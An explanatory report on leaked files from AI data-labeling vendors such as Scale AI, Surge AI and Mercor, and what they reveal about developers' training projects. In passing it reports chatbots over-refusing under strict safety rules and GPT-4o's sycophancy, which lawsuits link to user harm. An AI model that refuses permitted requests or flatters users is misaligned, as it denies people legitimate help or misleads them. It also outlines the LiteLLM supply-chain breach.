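# Leaks from data-labeling vendors and what they reveal about AI training projects

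## What do data vendors know about an AI developer's plans?

Data vendors are firms that produce, label or grade training data for AI developers. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the largest. A developer such as OpenAI or Google first trains a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. It then trains the model on a smaller, more carefully made set of data to behave in particular ways, such as following instructions, refusing some requests, or drafting a contract that a lawyer would accept. Vendors sell data for this second stage, most of it made by contractors they hire project by project. The contractors work from written project guidelines, which describe in plain language what the developer wants its model to do.

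Since 2024, a good deal of this material has leaked, meaning it became public without the vendors' permission. Scale AI and Surge AI left instructions in publicly accessible Google Docs, contractors passed files to reporters, and in 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor. Developers publish little about their training data, so leaks are one of the few ways outsiders can see what developers are teaching their models.

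How much an outsider can learn from a leak depends on how much the vendor knew. A vendor knows, often in great detail, what behavior the developer has asked for. It usually doesn't know which model the data is meant for, or whether the developer will use the data for training, for testing or not at all.

### The size of the business

Hovde (2025) estimates in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each of the leading AI companies spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. Mercor, which is three years old, has grown quickly on this spending. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reported that the company's November valuation was double that of October 2025, and that its annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing firm it is well above what the firm has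 actually earned. The Information, using Mercor's financial documents, put its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million.

Much of the money goes to workers. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which over a year would be nearly three-quarters of that $2 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), puts the company's network at more than five million experts, so nearly all of them have no work from it on any given day.

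About 91 percent of Mercor's first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. The company has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One vendor can therefore have orders from several rivals at once. The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

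Figures for the other vendors are rougher. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* covers Handshake, a college job site that now also sells training data. The remaining numbers are estimates from *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, by the investment researcher Sacra. They mix full-year figures with annualized monthly ones, so the table shows orders of magnitude but does not rank the vendors.

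| Vendor | Revenue | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over $2 billion | annualized, June 2026 | Riley |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | annualized, estimate | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | estimate | Sacra |
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion | annualized, spring 2026 | Hornstein and Weinberg |
| micro1 | $300 million | annualized, April 2026 | Sacra |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024, estimate | Sacra |

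### One project, from order to delivery

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at handling refund requests for online shops. The steps in this invented project are typical.

The client first sends the vendor an order specifying the skill, the number of examples, the format, the deadline and the price. The blogger seanzcai, in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, describes labs that build the practice software themselves and ask the vendor only for data to fit their specification. An outsider would find the client's name in the contract, along with some idea of how much the client valued the data. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in one part of this industry for the research group Epoch AI, heard that contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter and that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A client that paid for exclusivity presumably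 thought the material gave it an edge. The contract is probably one of the harder documents to obtain, because few people at the vendor need to see it.

Next the vendor turns the order into project guidelines and gives the project a code name. The guidelines for the refund project would define a good reply, show several good and bad ones, explain the scoring and settle awkward cases, such as a customer who has lost the receipt or one who threatens to sue. Of all the documents, the guidelines give an outsider the fullest picture of the behavior the client wants. The client's name is usually missing, because vendors tend to refer to the developer only as "the client".

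The vendor then recruits contractors through public job advertisements, which give the profession, language and pay. New contractors sign a confidentiality agreement, go through training slides or a video call, and join a chat channel with others on the project. A leaked channel would show roughly how many people are working and what confuses them. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 American data workers, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks for which nobody had adequately trained them. The sample was small and the union was campaigning for better conditions, but if the figure is even roughly right, a contractor's recollection of what a project was for is weaker evidence than the project's guidelines.

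The contractors now write or grade the material, and the vendor's software stores each prompt, answer and score. When they grade the client's own model, which may not yet be public, those records also show what it gets right and wrong. Reviewers check a share of the work and send some of it back. Their comments and the dated revisions of the guidelines show which points mattered most, since a rule added partway through a project usually responds to a mistake that somebody noticed.

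A vendor sees little of what happens to its data after delivery. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the company's product to generate model solutions or for reinforcement learning, the founder called the question "pretty hard to answer". The client may also keep the data for evaluation, which measures a model without changing it. An employee of another firm estimated that it received ten to twenty times as many requests for training as for benchmarks. A file delivered in that part of the market was therefore probably meant for training, though the file alone can't confirm this.

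### What the contractors make

A written demonstration pairs a prompt with an ideal response that the developer trains the model to imitate. For the refund project, a contractor might invent a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, then write a reply apologizing, asking for the order number, and explaining how long the refund will take.

For preference ratings, a contractor reads two replies that a model has written to the kettle customer and picks the better one, or scores each. The developer commonly trains a second model to predict those judgments, then trains the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker describes grading an assistant's responses from 1 to 5 and typing a justification for each grade. The project manager wanted those justifications copied word for word from the scoring guidelines. On a project like that, the ratings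 reflect the vendor's written standard far more than the contractor's taste, so a copy of the guidelines would give an outsider most of what the ratings contain.

A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of criteria. A rubric for the kettle reply might award three points for stating the 30-day limit, five for promising nothing that the shop's policy forbids, and one for staying under 120 words. A model can then use the rubric to score thousands of attempts without a person reading them.

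A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated workspace where the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. For refunds, it might be a copy of a shop's order system, filled with made-up customers, plus an automatic check that the right order has received exactly one refund. Barber and Denain describe real types, such as a copy of Airbnb where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, or a copy of Excel where it builds a pivot table. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and counts more than 35 companies selling environments. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing sell them too.

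Reinforcement learning environments can reveal how capable a model is, which the other material may not. This kind of training compares better and worse attempts at the same task, so a task that the model always fails or always solves teaches it nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one might discard a task once the success rate reached about 70 percent. A vendor that has these success rates for a client's unreleased model has a measurement of what the model could do on a particular date.

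### Answering and acting

A model asked to reply to a customer who wants a refund produces one piece of text. A person can read it before it goes out and still has to issue the refund. If the model is asked to log in, find the order and issue the refund itself, it has to take perhaps a dozen actions, each of which changes what it sees next. If it opens the wrong customer's record early on, the later steps go wrong as well, and it may pay out money by mistake.

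Agentic training teaches a model to pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as using software to issue a refund. Fairly concrete signs of it in a vendor's files would be a list of tools the model may use, a starting state for the workspace, and a check of its final state. The type of material is a less reliable sign. A math problem with an automatic grader involves reinforcement learning but no actions in the world. A recording of a skilled worker processing twenty refunds serves the same purpose as a written demonstration, but a model that learns from it is learning to act.

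SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. Mercor acquired a startup, Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice on. It is public knowledge that developers train agents, but much less is public about how much of this training each developer does and for which kinds of work.

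Some proposals for governing AI depend on what developers train their models to do. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should keep building AI tools but not systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. A rule based on either proposal would need evidence of what models are being trained to do. The amount of computing in a training run can't provide it, since a system that answers questions and one that acts can use the same amount. Vendor files might provide it to a monitor, meaning any outside body, official or not, that tries to find out what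 developers are training. The refund project alone would prove little, because Aguirre's proposal concerns autonomy combined with generality. A monitor would want evidence that one client had ordered agentic projects across many kinds of work.

### How the files get out

In an accidental exposure, the vendor leaves files open to anyone with the link, as Scale AI and Surge AI did. Project guidelines are probably the most likely documents to leak this way, because the vendor has to share them with hundreds or thousands of contractors, and a link that opens without a password is the easiest way to do it. Nobody chooses which files are exposed, so dull projects can appear alongside alarming ones.

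In a worker disclosure, a contractor or employee deliberately gives material to a reporter or the public. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which describes the people who read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models, is based on leaked internal documents and real user prompts, most likely from someone close to the work. People who hand over such files risk losing their jobs and breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the material tends to concern something they found objectionable. A contractor who spent a month on simulated refunds would have little reason to call a reporter, even if the project was entirely agentic.

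In a breach, outsiders steal a vendor's data. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that a group using the name Lapsus$ claimed in March 2026 to have taken four terabytes from Mercor. Thieves can get material that contractors never see, including contracts and source code, but they also take contractors' identity documents and interview recordings. They have a motive to exaggerate because they are selling what they took. Writing days after the theft, Kannegieter could not tell how much of the data was training material and how much was about the experts who made that material.

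## What did the files left open by Scale AI and Surge AI reveal?

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had accidentally exposed files on its work for Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by keeping them in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. In July, the business magazine Inc. found that Surge AI had exposed a set of its safety guidelines in the same way. A week later, Business Insider found a collection of Surge's files about its work for Anthropic.

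Nearly everything the reporters published from these files concerns how a chatbot should talk, such as what tone to take or which requests to refuse. The files with the clearest dates were between one and two years old when the stories were published.

### Why Scale worked from public links

The first story, *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT* (Rollet, 2025), appeared in Business Insider on 13 June 2025 and described how Scale's contractors had worked on Google's chatbot. Eleven days later, Business Insider published a broader account after its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 Google Docs. One document had more than 300 pages and linked to many others.

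The story drew more attention because Meta had just agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale, which held confidential files belonging to Google and xAI, two of Meta's competitors. Some of those files were already open to the public.

The owner of a Google Doc can share it with specific email addresses or with anyone who has the link. For a project with 500 contractors and 20 documents, sharing by email address means granting 10,000 separate permissions and updating them whenever a contractor joins, leaves or changes projects. Sharing by link means changing only 20 settings. Scale had at least 240,000 contractors, so sharing by link saved a lot of clerical work. Five contractors told Business Insider that the practice was widespread at the company, and one published description called the system "incredibly janky".

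Scale could instead have created a mailing group for each project and shared the files with that group, leaving one membership list per project to maintain. Maintaining the lists would still have taken time, and a vendor that hires hundreds of freelancers in a week and loses many of them the next may well have decided that it wasn't worth the effort.

Anyone who has the address of a Google Doc shared by open link can read it, but the address contains a long random string that nobody could guess, so a stranger needs to get a first link from someone, most likely a contractor. That document may link to others that are also open. Reporters probably got from a few files to 85 this way. The 85 were the files within reach of wherever the reporters started, and nothing suggests that they were a representative sample of Scale's projects. Scale may also have been doing kinds of work that don't appear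 in them.

Strangers could also edit some of the files. They could have changed a rule in a project's guidelines, and a contractor might have followed it. The possibility of such edits makes a copy of one of these files slightly weaker evidence of what Scale or its client wrote. But Google Docs shows a document's revision history to anyone who can edit it, so a stranger could also have seen what had changed and when.

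The files also contained a lot of information about Scale's contractors. Spreadsheets listed thousands of them by personal Gmail address, with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks", and another "move all cheating taskers". Others recorded pay disputes or named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". The contractors had no say in any of this and lost privacy when the files were exposed. The labels are mildly useful to outsiders interested in the models, because they show that Scale itself doubted some of the data it was producing.

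### Google: Project Bulba

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scale's project to improve Bard was codenamed Bulba. According to Business Insider, contractors generated thousands of responses with ChatGPT, compared them with Bard's, and used them to bring Bard's answers up to at least the same standard. Business Insider's headline included the instruction "Make it BETTER than GPT". Scale offered a 15 percent bonus for beating GPT-4, the strongest model behind ChatGPT at the time.

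Scale's managers conceded that ChatGPT's answers were often better than Bard's, with better formatting and more interesting facts. These differences are as much about presentation as knowledge, and a contractor can fix them by rewriting Bard's answers. Correcting factual errors would have required the contractor to know the right facts.

In the largest single comparison in the reporting, from October 2023, Scale compared 1,729 of Bard's answers with GPT-4's. If the answers were a random sample, a win rate calculated from them would be accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a chatbot that wins 40 percent of the time from one that wins 45 percent. Google could have used a figure like that to see whether a month's work had improved Bard.

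Public leaderboards in 2023 already ranked Google's models below GPT-4, so an outsider who saw the comparison would not have been surprised that Google was behind. The files also show that Google's vendor was using a competitor's product as the standard for each answer and paying contractors extra to beat it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, so it matters whether Google trained Bard on this material or only evaluated Bard with it, which remains in dispute.

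Scale also left open at least seven instruction manuals marked confidential. They described Bard's problems, including its trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Some of the files had Google's branding, although vendors usually leave out the client's name.

A manual of this kind is probably the most sensitive item in the exposure, or was at the time. A company will admit that its chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, but it is much less likely to publish a list, with examples, of the kinds of question the chatbot handles badly. A competitor would have found such a list useful in the autumn of 2023. By the time Business Insider wrote about the manuals, Google had dropped the Bard name and replaced Bard with several generations of Gemini models.

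Inc. obtained other internal documents about the same work that are less flattering about what Scale delivered. Scale meant to staff a program called "Bulba Experts" with people who knew the subjects they wrote about. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Inc. reported, contractors flooded it with what Scale's files called spam: gibberish, wrong information, and reasoning they got from ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many of the spammers were paid anyway. A former queue manager, who approved submissions, said that nobody checked whether contractors held the degrees the client had asked for, and that a staffing team had once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team.

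Scale responded partly by excluding people by country. In memos and guidelines, it told staff to turn away or remove contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. On the same client's work, Scale was asking some contractors to consult ChatGPT while trying to catch others who had done so without permission.

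A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly right, since a vendor can have a lot of spam in its queue and still filter out most of it before delivery. Only Google could say how much got through. Without that figure, the manuals are good evidence of what Google wanted from Bard but much weaker evidence of what Bard's training data looked like.

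### xAI and Meta: teaching chatbots to speak

The xAI and Meta files are newer, and the parts reporters described are mostly about voice. xAI's "Project Xylophone" included a list of 700 prompts meant to make the company's chatbot, Grok, better at spoken conversation on a wide range of topics.

A list of prompts reveals less than a rubric does. The 700 prompts show which subjects xAI wanted its model to be able to chat about, but not what xAI considered a good reply. They also don't show the size of the project, because ten contractors or a thousand could have worked from the same list.

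Business Insider also counted at least 10 generative AI projects that Scale was running for xAI as of April 2025, one of which involved coding, and at least 21 for Meta. These counts may be the most useful facts for working out what a developer is training, because they give some idea of how much the reporting leaves out. Scale had at least 31 projects for these two clients, and reporters described the contents of only a handful. The counts don't show how large each project was, so one of the 21 Meta projects could have accounted for most of the money. They also leave out clients' orders with other vendors.

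The open files for Meta's projects included labeled clips of good and bad speech and documents setting out how expressive a voice should be. For speech, examples convey the standard better than written rules do. Two contractors will differ on what counts as a warm voice that doesn't sound false, but they are more likely to agree after hearing one clip that Meta approved and another that it rejected. An outsider with the clips could learn the standard the same way.

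A Meta voice project had already received some attention in May 2025, though it isn't clear how those files got out. The blog Mr Branding (2025) described how people recorded themselves in playful or emotional tones to teach the AI different moods and personas. Some prompts called for a wizard or an excited student. Sex, politics, violence, real people and impersonations were off limits. People on the project said that they often couldn't tell what was allowed, and that some prompts invited conversation that felt unusually personal.

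Both sets of material suggest that Meta cared a good deal about how its assistant sounded and wanted it to be engaging to talk to. This is a fairly open commercial aim for a company that sells social products. It also worries people who think users may become too attached to chatbots, and a written instruction to sound emotional, in Meta's own terms, would be useful to them.

### Surge's safety guidelines

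Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (15 July 2025) describes an 83-page document titled "Updated Safety Guidance", last updated on 16 July 2024. Surge wrote it for contractors who judge whether a chatbot's replies on sensitive subjects are acceptable. These contractors work through a Surge subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. Inc. did not tie the document to any one client, though Surge's clients include Google and OpenAI.

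Surge had revised the rules mainly to loosen them, telling contractors in the introduction that most of the changes "allow the chatbots to do MORE than we allowed them to do before". It also warned that contractors who marked a reply as unsafe when they personally thought it was fine were probably misreading or overthinking the rules. Contractors had presumably been marking too many replies as unsafe, and if their judgments went into training, a chatbot would have learned to refuse too much.

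Many of the rules depend on how a user phrases the request. A chatbot should not answer "how do I break into an office building?", but if the user asks "how do people break into office buildings?", it may explain in general terms that they avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. It can't give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun, but it can explain how manufacturers make guns and compare types of guns. It should refuse to write an essay about gay people all pushing an agenda, but it may tell a joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting (Surge's example is about straight and gay French fries).

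The problem with the first pair is that a burglar who gets a refusal can change "I" to "people" and ask again. The rule makes more sense if its purpose is to limit the detail in an answer, since the permitted reply is supposed to be high-level, and a burglar already knows general things such as to look for an unlocked door. In that case, the wording of the question only tells the contractor what sort of answer to expect. But the contractor has to judge this hundreds of times, from one line of text, without knowing who typed it. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who studies digital labor, told Inc. that there was "a very murky, gray zone" about what chatbots may say, and that the work was more skilled than people assume.

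Under the guidelines, medical advice was "always prohibited", and the chatbot was to give a "punt disclaimer" telling the user to consult a healthcare professional. By July 2025 popular chatbots were commonly discussing symptoms and test results, so this rule was either out of date or stricter than the products the guidelines might have helped to train.

Inc. also picked out a rule telling contractors that "Claims of AI taking over the world is not a dangerous content violation" and that they should mark such claims as unrelated to safety. Inc. took this to mean that Surge saw no cause for concern in superintelligent AI, and le Bonniec thought it showed a belief that technology will solve every problem. The rule doesn't support either reading very well, because someone very worried about AI takeover could also have written it. It deals with whether a piece of text could hurt somebody, as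 instructions for a weapon could, and neither a story about robots seizing power nor a serious discussion of the danger is harmful in that way.

When Inc. asked about the document, Surge took it down and replied that it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". A spokesperson said the examples were deliberately provocative because models have to learn what danger looks like, as a doctor has to know illness. Futurism, covering Inc.'s story, thought Surge was playing down the document.

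The guidelines were last updated 364 days before Inc. published, so the version Inc. read can't have been "several years" old. The original might have been, since the title and introduction both refer to earlier rules. Surge could have been using the guidelines for internal research, either to train its own models or to test how well contractors follow rules. But the document gives contractors working instructions for marking replies, so an outsider would need further evidence before dismissing it as an experiment.

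### The websites for Anthropic's models

Eight days after Inc.'s story, Business Insider published *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI Models* (2025). Surge had left files about its work for Anthropic on Google Drive, where anyone with the link could open them, and locked them shortly after the reporters contacted the company. One file was a spreadsheet listing the websites contractors could use while working on Anthropic's models and the ones they had to avoid.

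The permitted list, which contractors could draw on when they wrote prompts and answers, had more than 120 sites in fields that included academia, healthcare, law and finance. Ten belonged to American universities, including Harvard, Yale, Northwestern and the University of Chicago. The list also included Bloomberg, the New England Journal of Medicine, the Mayo Clinic, Cambridge University Press, the US National Archives and a list of United Nations treaties. The barred list had more than 50 sites, and Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* named The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley among them.

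It is unclear why Harvard was allowed and Stanford forbidden. Tom's Guide guessed that the reason was licensing or copyright, noting that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its data. That fits Reddit and perhaps the newspapers, but it doesn't explain the whole list, because many of the permitted sites also restrict their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar, an investment research firm, were all listed as "sites you can use", and all three told Business Insider they had no agreement with Anthropic for training on their material. Perhaps somebody was avoiding the organizations most likely to sue and taking a chance on the rest. Surge declined to comment on the list, and Anthropic said it had not known the spreadsheet existed.

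According to Business Insider, the other files showed that Surge was trying to make Anthropic's model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. The last aim probably explains the spreadsheet, since contractors need sources to check whether a model has quoted them correctly. Surge may have chosen serious sources in medicine, law and finance because Anthropic expected professionals to use the model, but that is a guess. Someone at Surge could have produced much the same list by writing down the most respectable sites they could think of.

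Business Insider put both lists online, so anyone can read and count the entries instead of relying on a reporter's examples. The lists show what Surge told its contractors to do, but not whether they did it. A contractor could have copied a paragraph from a barred site without any sign of it in the spreadsheet.

### How old the work was

A file's age is the time between the work it describes and the day a reporter published it. Some of the dates below are only limits inferred from other facts. The Bard manuals, for instance, can't be much later than February 2024, when Google renamed the chatbot Gemini, and Project Xylophone can't be older than xAI, which Musk founded in 2023.

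| Material | Client | When the work was done | When it became public | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Bulba comparisons | Google | July to October 2023 | 13 June 2025 | 20 to 23 months |
| Seven confidential manuals | Google | March 2023 to about February 2024 | 24 June 2025 | about 16 to 27 months |
| Project Xylophone prompts | xAI | 2023 at the earliest | June 2025 | about two years at most |
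| Speech samples | Meta | not clear | June 2025 | not clear |
| Project counts | xAI, Meta | April 2025 | June 2025 | about 2 months |
| Safety guidelines | none named | last updated 16 July 2024 | 15 July 2025 | 12 months |
| Website lists | Anthropic | not clear | 23 July 2025 | not clear |

Xylophone is probably much newer than its limit suggests. xAI added a voice mode to Grok in February 2025, and a company would normally order spoken conversation data shortly before launching such a product or while improving it afterwards.

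The Bulba files may have been open for the whole 20 months before a reporter found them. Contractors described Scale's links as open from the start, and if these were, anyone with a link could have read the October 2023 comparisons that same month. A competitor with a friend among Scale's contractors, or a monitor who went looking, might have found them sooner.

Files exposed this way are also likely to be old. Nobody has much incentive to restrict access to a finished project's files, so they accumulate. If a vendor has left its documents open for three years, most of them will describe projects that have ended.

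By June 2025 Google had released Gemini 2.5, and the faults in the Bard manuals were of historical interest. But the manuals still showed how Google's contractors had worked to catch up with a competitor, which would have been hard to find out any other way.

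## What came out through workers and through theft?

Contractors at firms other than Scale gave Bloomberg the instructions for rating Bard two years before reporters found Scale's manuals for the chatbot in open Google Docs. They did it deliberately, because they thought the work was going badly. Workers on later projects for Google and OpenAI did much the same. The theft from Mercor in March 2026 was probably far larger than any of these disclosures, but Mercor has said very little about what it exposed about clients' projects.

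### Rating Bard in three minutes

Bloomberg published Alba's *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* on 12 July 2023. Six people described their work on Google's products, which they were then doing through outside firms such as the data vendor Appen and the consulting company Accenture. Workers also shared documents, including rating instructions that Bloomberg posted online.

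Raters scored each answer for helpfulness on six criteria, including how specific, current and coherent it was. They also had to look for harmful or misleading content, but only "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". When judging helpfulness, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the instructions treated this as a minor error. Another example dealt with the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline.

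The Moonwalker rule is reasonable, since a wrong release date matters little to someone asking who Jackson was. But a rater needs to know the subject to tell a minor error from a serious one, and three minutes isn't long enough to learn about lisinopril. Ratings made this way would tend to reward answers that sound right.

Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes another task, in which raters received a question, an AI-generated response, and a few sentences with their sources. Google warned that the AI text might often misrepresent a source or add things that weren't in it. This warning is probably the most revealing part of the documents, because Google was presenting its AI products as resources for health and education at the time.

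The workers complained of pay as low as $14 an hour, minimal training and rushed deadlines. They also thought the rush would make Bard worse. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, had written to Congress in May that the pace could produce a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In June, Appen told six workers that it had eliminated their jobs for business reasons. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Appen had dismissed them for organizing, because of Stackhouse's letter, and they got their jobs back before the end of the month.

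Google replied that it was "simply not the employer" of these workers and that their employers set their pay and hours. It also suggested that some who worried about accuracy might have been rating tone or presentation, and it said that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". Ratings can still affect a chatbot indirectly, usually through a second model trained to predict them.

One rater's task included an answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google said that it didn't train Bard on ChatGPT data, and the raters wondered where the answer had come from. Google may have been using Appen to compare the two chatbots, since the Scale files show Scale's contractors comparing Bard's answers with ChatGPT's from that same month.

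Accenture's contractors wrote ideal responses for Bard. One day they might write a Shakespearean poem about dragons, and another day debug code. For a short time they had to review obscene and violent prompts instead. After one of them filed a complaint with human resources, the project abruptly ended for the American team, while some of their counterparts in Manila kept working on Bard.

### A rule change for Gemini's raters

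The next disclosure from Google's raters, in December 2024, concerned a change to a rule that had let them skip questions too far outside their knowledge. The raters worked on Gemini, Bard's successor, for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, belongs to Hitachi. TipRanks credits the story to Charles Rollet of TechCrunch, who six months later wrote the first Business Insider article about Scale's open files.

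Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions of the rule. Under the old version, raters were to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise", for instance in coding or math. Under the new version, they were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful.

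The contractors objected, apparently because they feared that Gemini would become more likely to give people wrong information on sensitive subjects such as health. Google told Engadget that its raters "perform a wide range of tasks across many different Google products and platforms".

The change matters little if Google discarded the ratings flagged with these notes, or used them only to judge layout and tone. But if Google counted them like any other rating, people who couldn't tell whether a cardiology answer was right were helping to decide which cardiology answers Gemini should give. The guideline alone doesn't show how Google used the ratings, and a GlobalLogic rater would have had no way of finding out. In 2023, Bard's raters told Bloomberg that they didn't know where their feedback went.

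This small disclosure still has two advantages over most of the material from Scale and Surge. TechCrunch had Google's wording before and after the change, so readers could see the direction of the change. The disclosure was also fresh, since Engadget covered it only about a week after Google issued the new instruction.

### Project Lily

The documents that 404 Media described in September 2026 covered much more of a project. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system, and people's real conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, summarize what each person seems to want, and then rate and critique several of ChatGPT's replies.

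According to the guides, an excellent reply is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors were also training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Outsiders could have guessed that OpenAI wanted this, because several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. The leak also reveals some of the method, which is ordinary preference rating applied to real conversations instead of invented ones like the broken kettle.

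The use of real conversations raised privacy concerns. Contractors don't see usernames, but some prompts come with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include roughly where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. OpenAI said it filters out personal information before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

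Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" was analyzing their conversations. The remark suggests that the person spoke at least partly out of discomfort about privacy.

404 Media didn't quote any of the prompts, to protect its source. If OpenAI had shown a particular conversation to only three reviewers, printing a line of it would have narrowed the search to three people. Readers therefore have to trust Cox's description of the prompts, whereas anyone could read Bloomberg's copy of the Bard instructions.

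### The theft from Mercor

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to various companies' AI models. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the problem to their automated release system. The system ran Trivy, a tool that scans code for security flaws, without specifying a version. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the tampered copy could read the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish its releases. On 24 March 2026 the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes.

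Forty minutes was long enough to reach many companies. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, which averages about 90,000 downloads every 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older versions, but a company whose systems automatically fetched the newest release would have installed the malicious code, which collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

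Mercor confirmed on 1 April that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, and gave a fuller account on 25 June, after finishing its investigation. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, the company said that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor also said that it had detected and blocked the activity quickly, but its dates allow for nearly a week of access, ending on the day the thieves advertised what they had taken.

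The letter covered only personal information. In a public notice the same day, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, but no employee data. It said the impact on customers' information was also "very limited" because many customers have contractors work on the customers' own platforms. Mercor said it had given each customer the findings relevant to that customer.

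The four-terabyte figure comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group that listed Mercor on its website on 30 March and claimed to have taken more than that amount, including source code and proprietary information, according to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported the claim as hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor didn't respond to Nolan's specific questions about the claim for *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), and it gave no total in June. The Next Web presented the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but nothing in Mercor's statements supports that.

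Even if the figure is right, it is almost useless for estimating how much client material the thieves got. According to the thieves and court filings, about three of the four terabytes were interview recordings and identity documents. Video takes up far more space than text. Ten thousand sets of project guidelines, at a megabyte each, would make up a quarter of one percent of the total.

It isn't certain that Lapsus$ itself broke in. Researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP, and Nolan reported that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Security researchers at Wiz believed the two groups had begun working together.

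### What the clients did

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. Wired broke the story, and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), summarizing it, reported that the pause was indefinite and that OpenAI was continuing its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause and an investigation to The Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 22 April 2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

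Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor, citing its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. By 10 July, Dina (2026) was reporting in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. This seems hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim in its June notice that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or it may have meant only its remaining customers.

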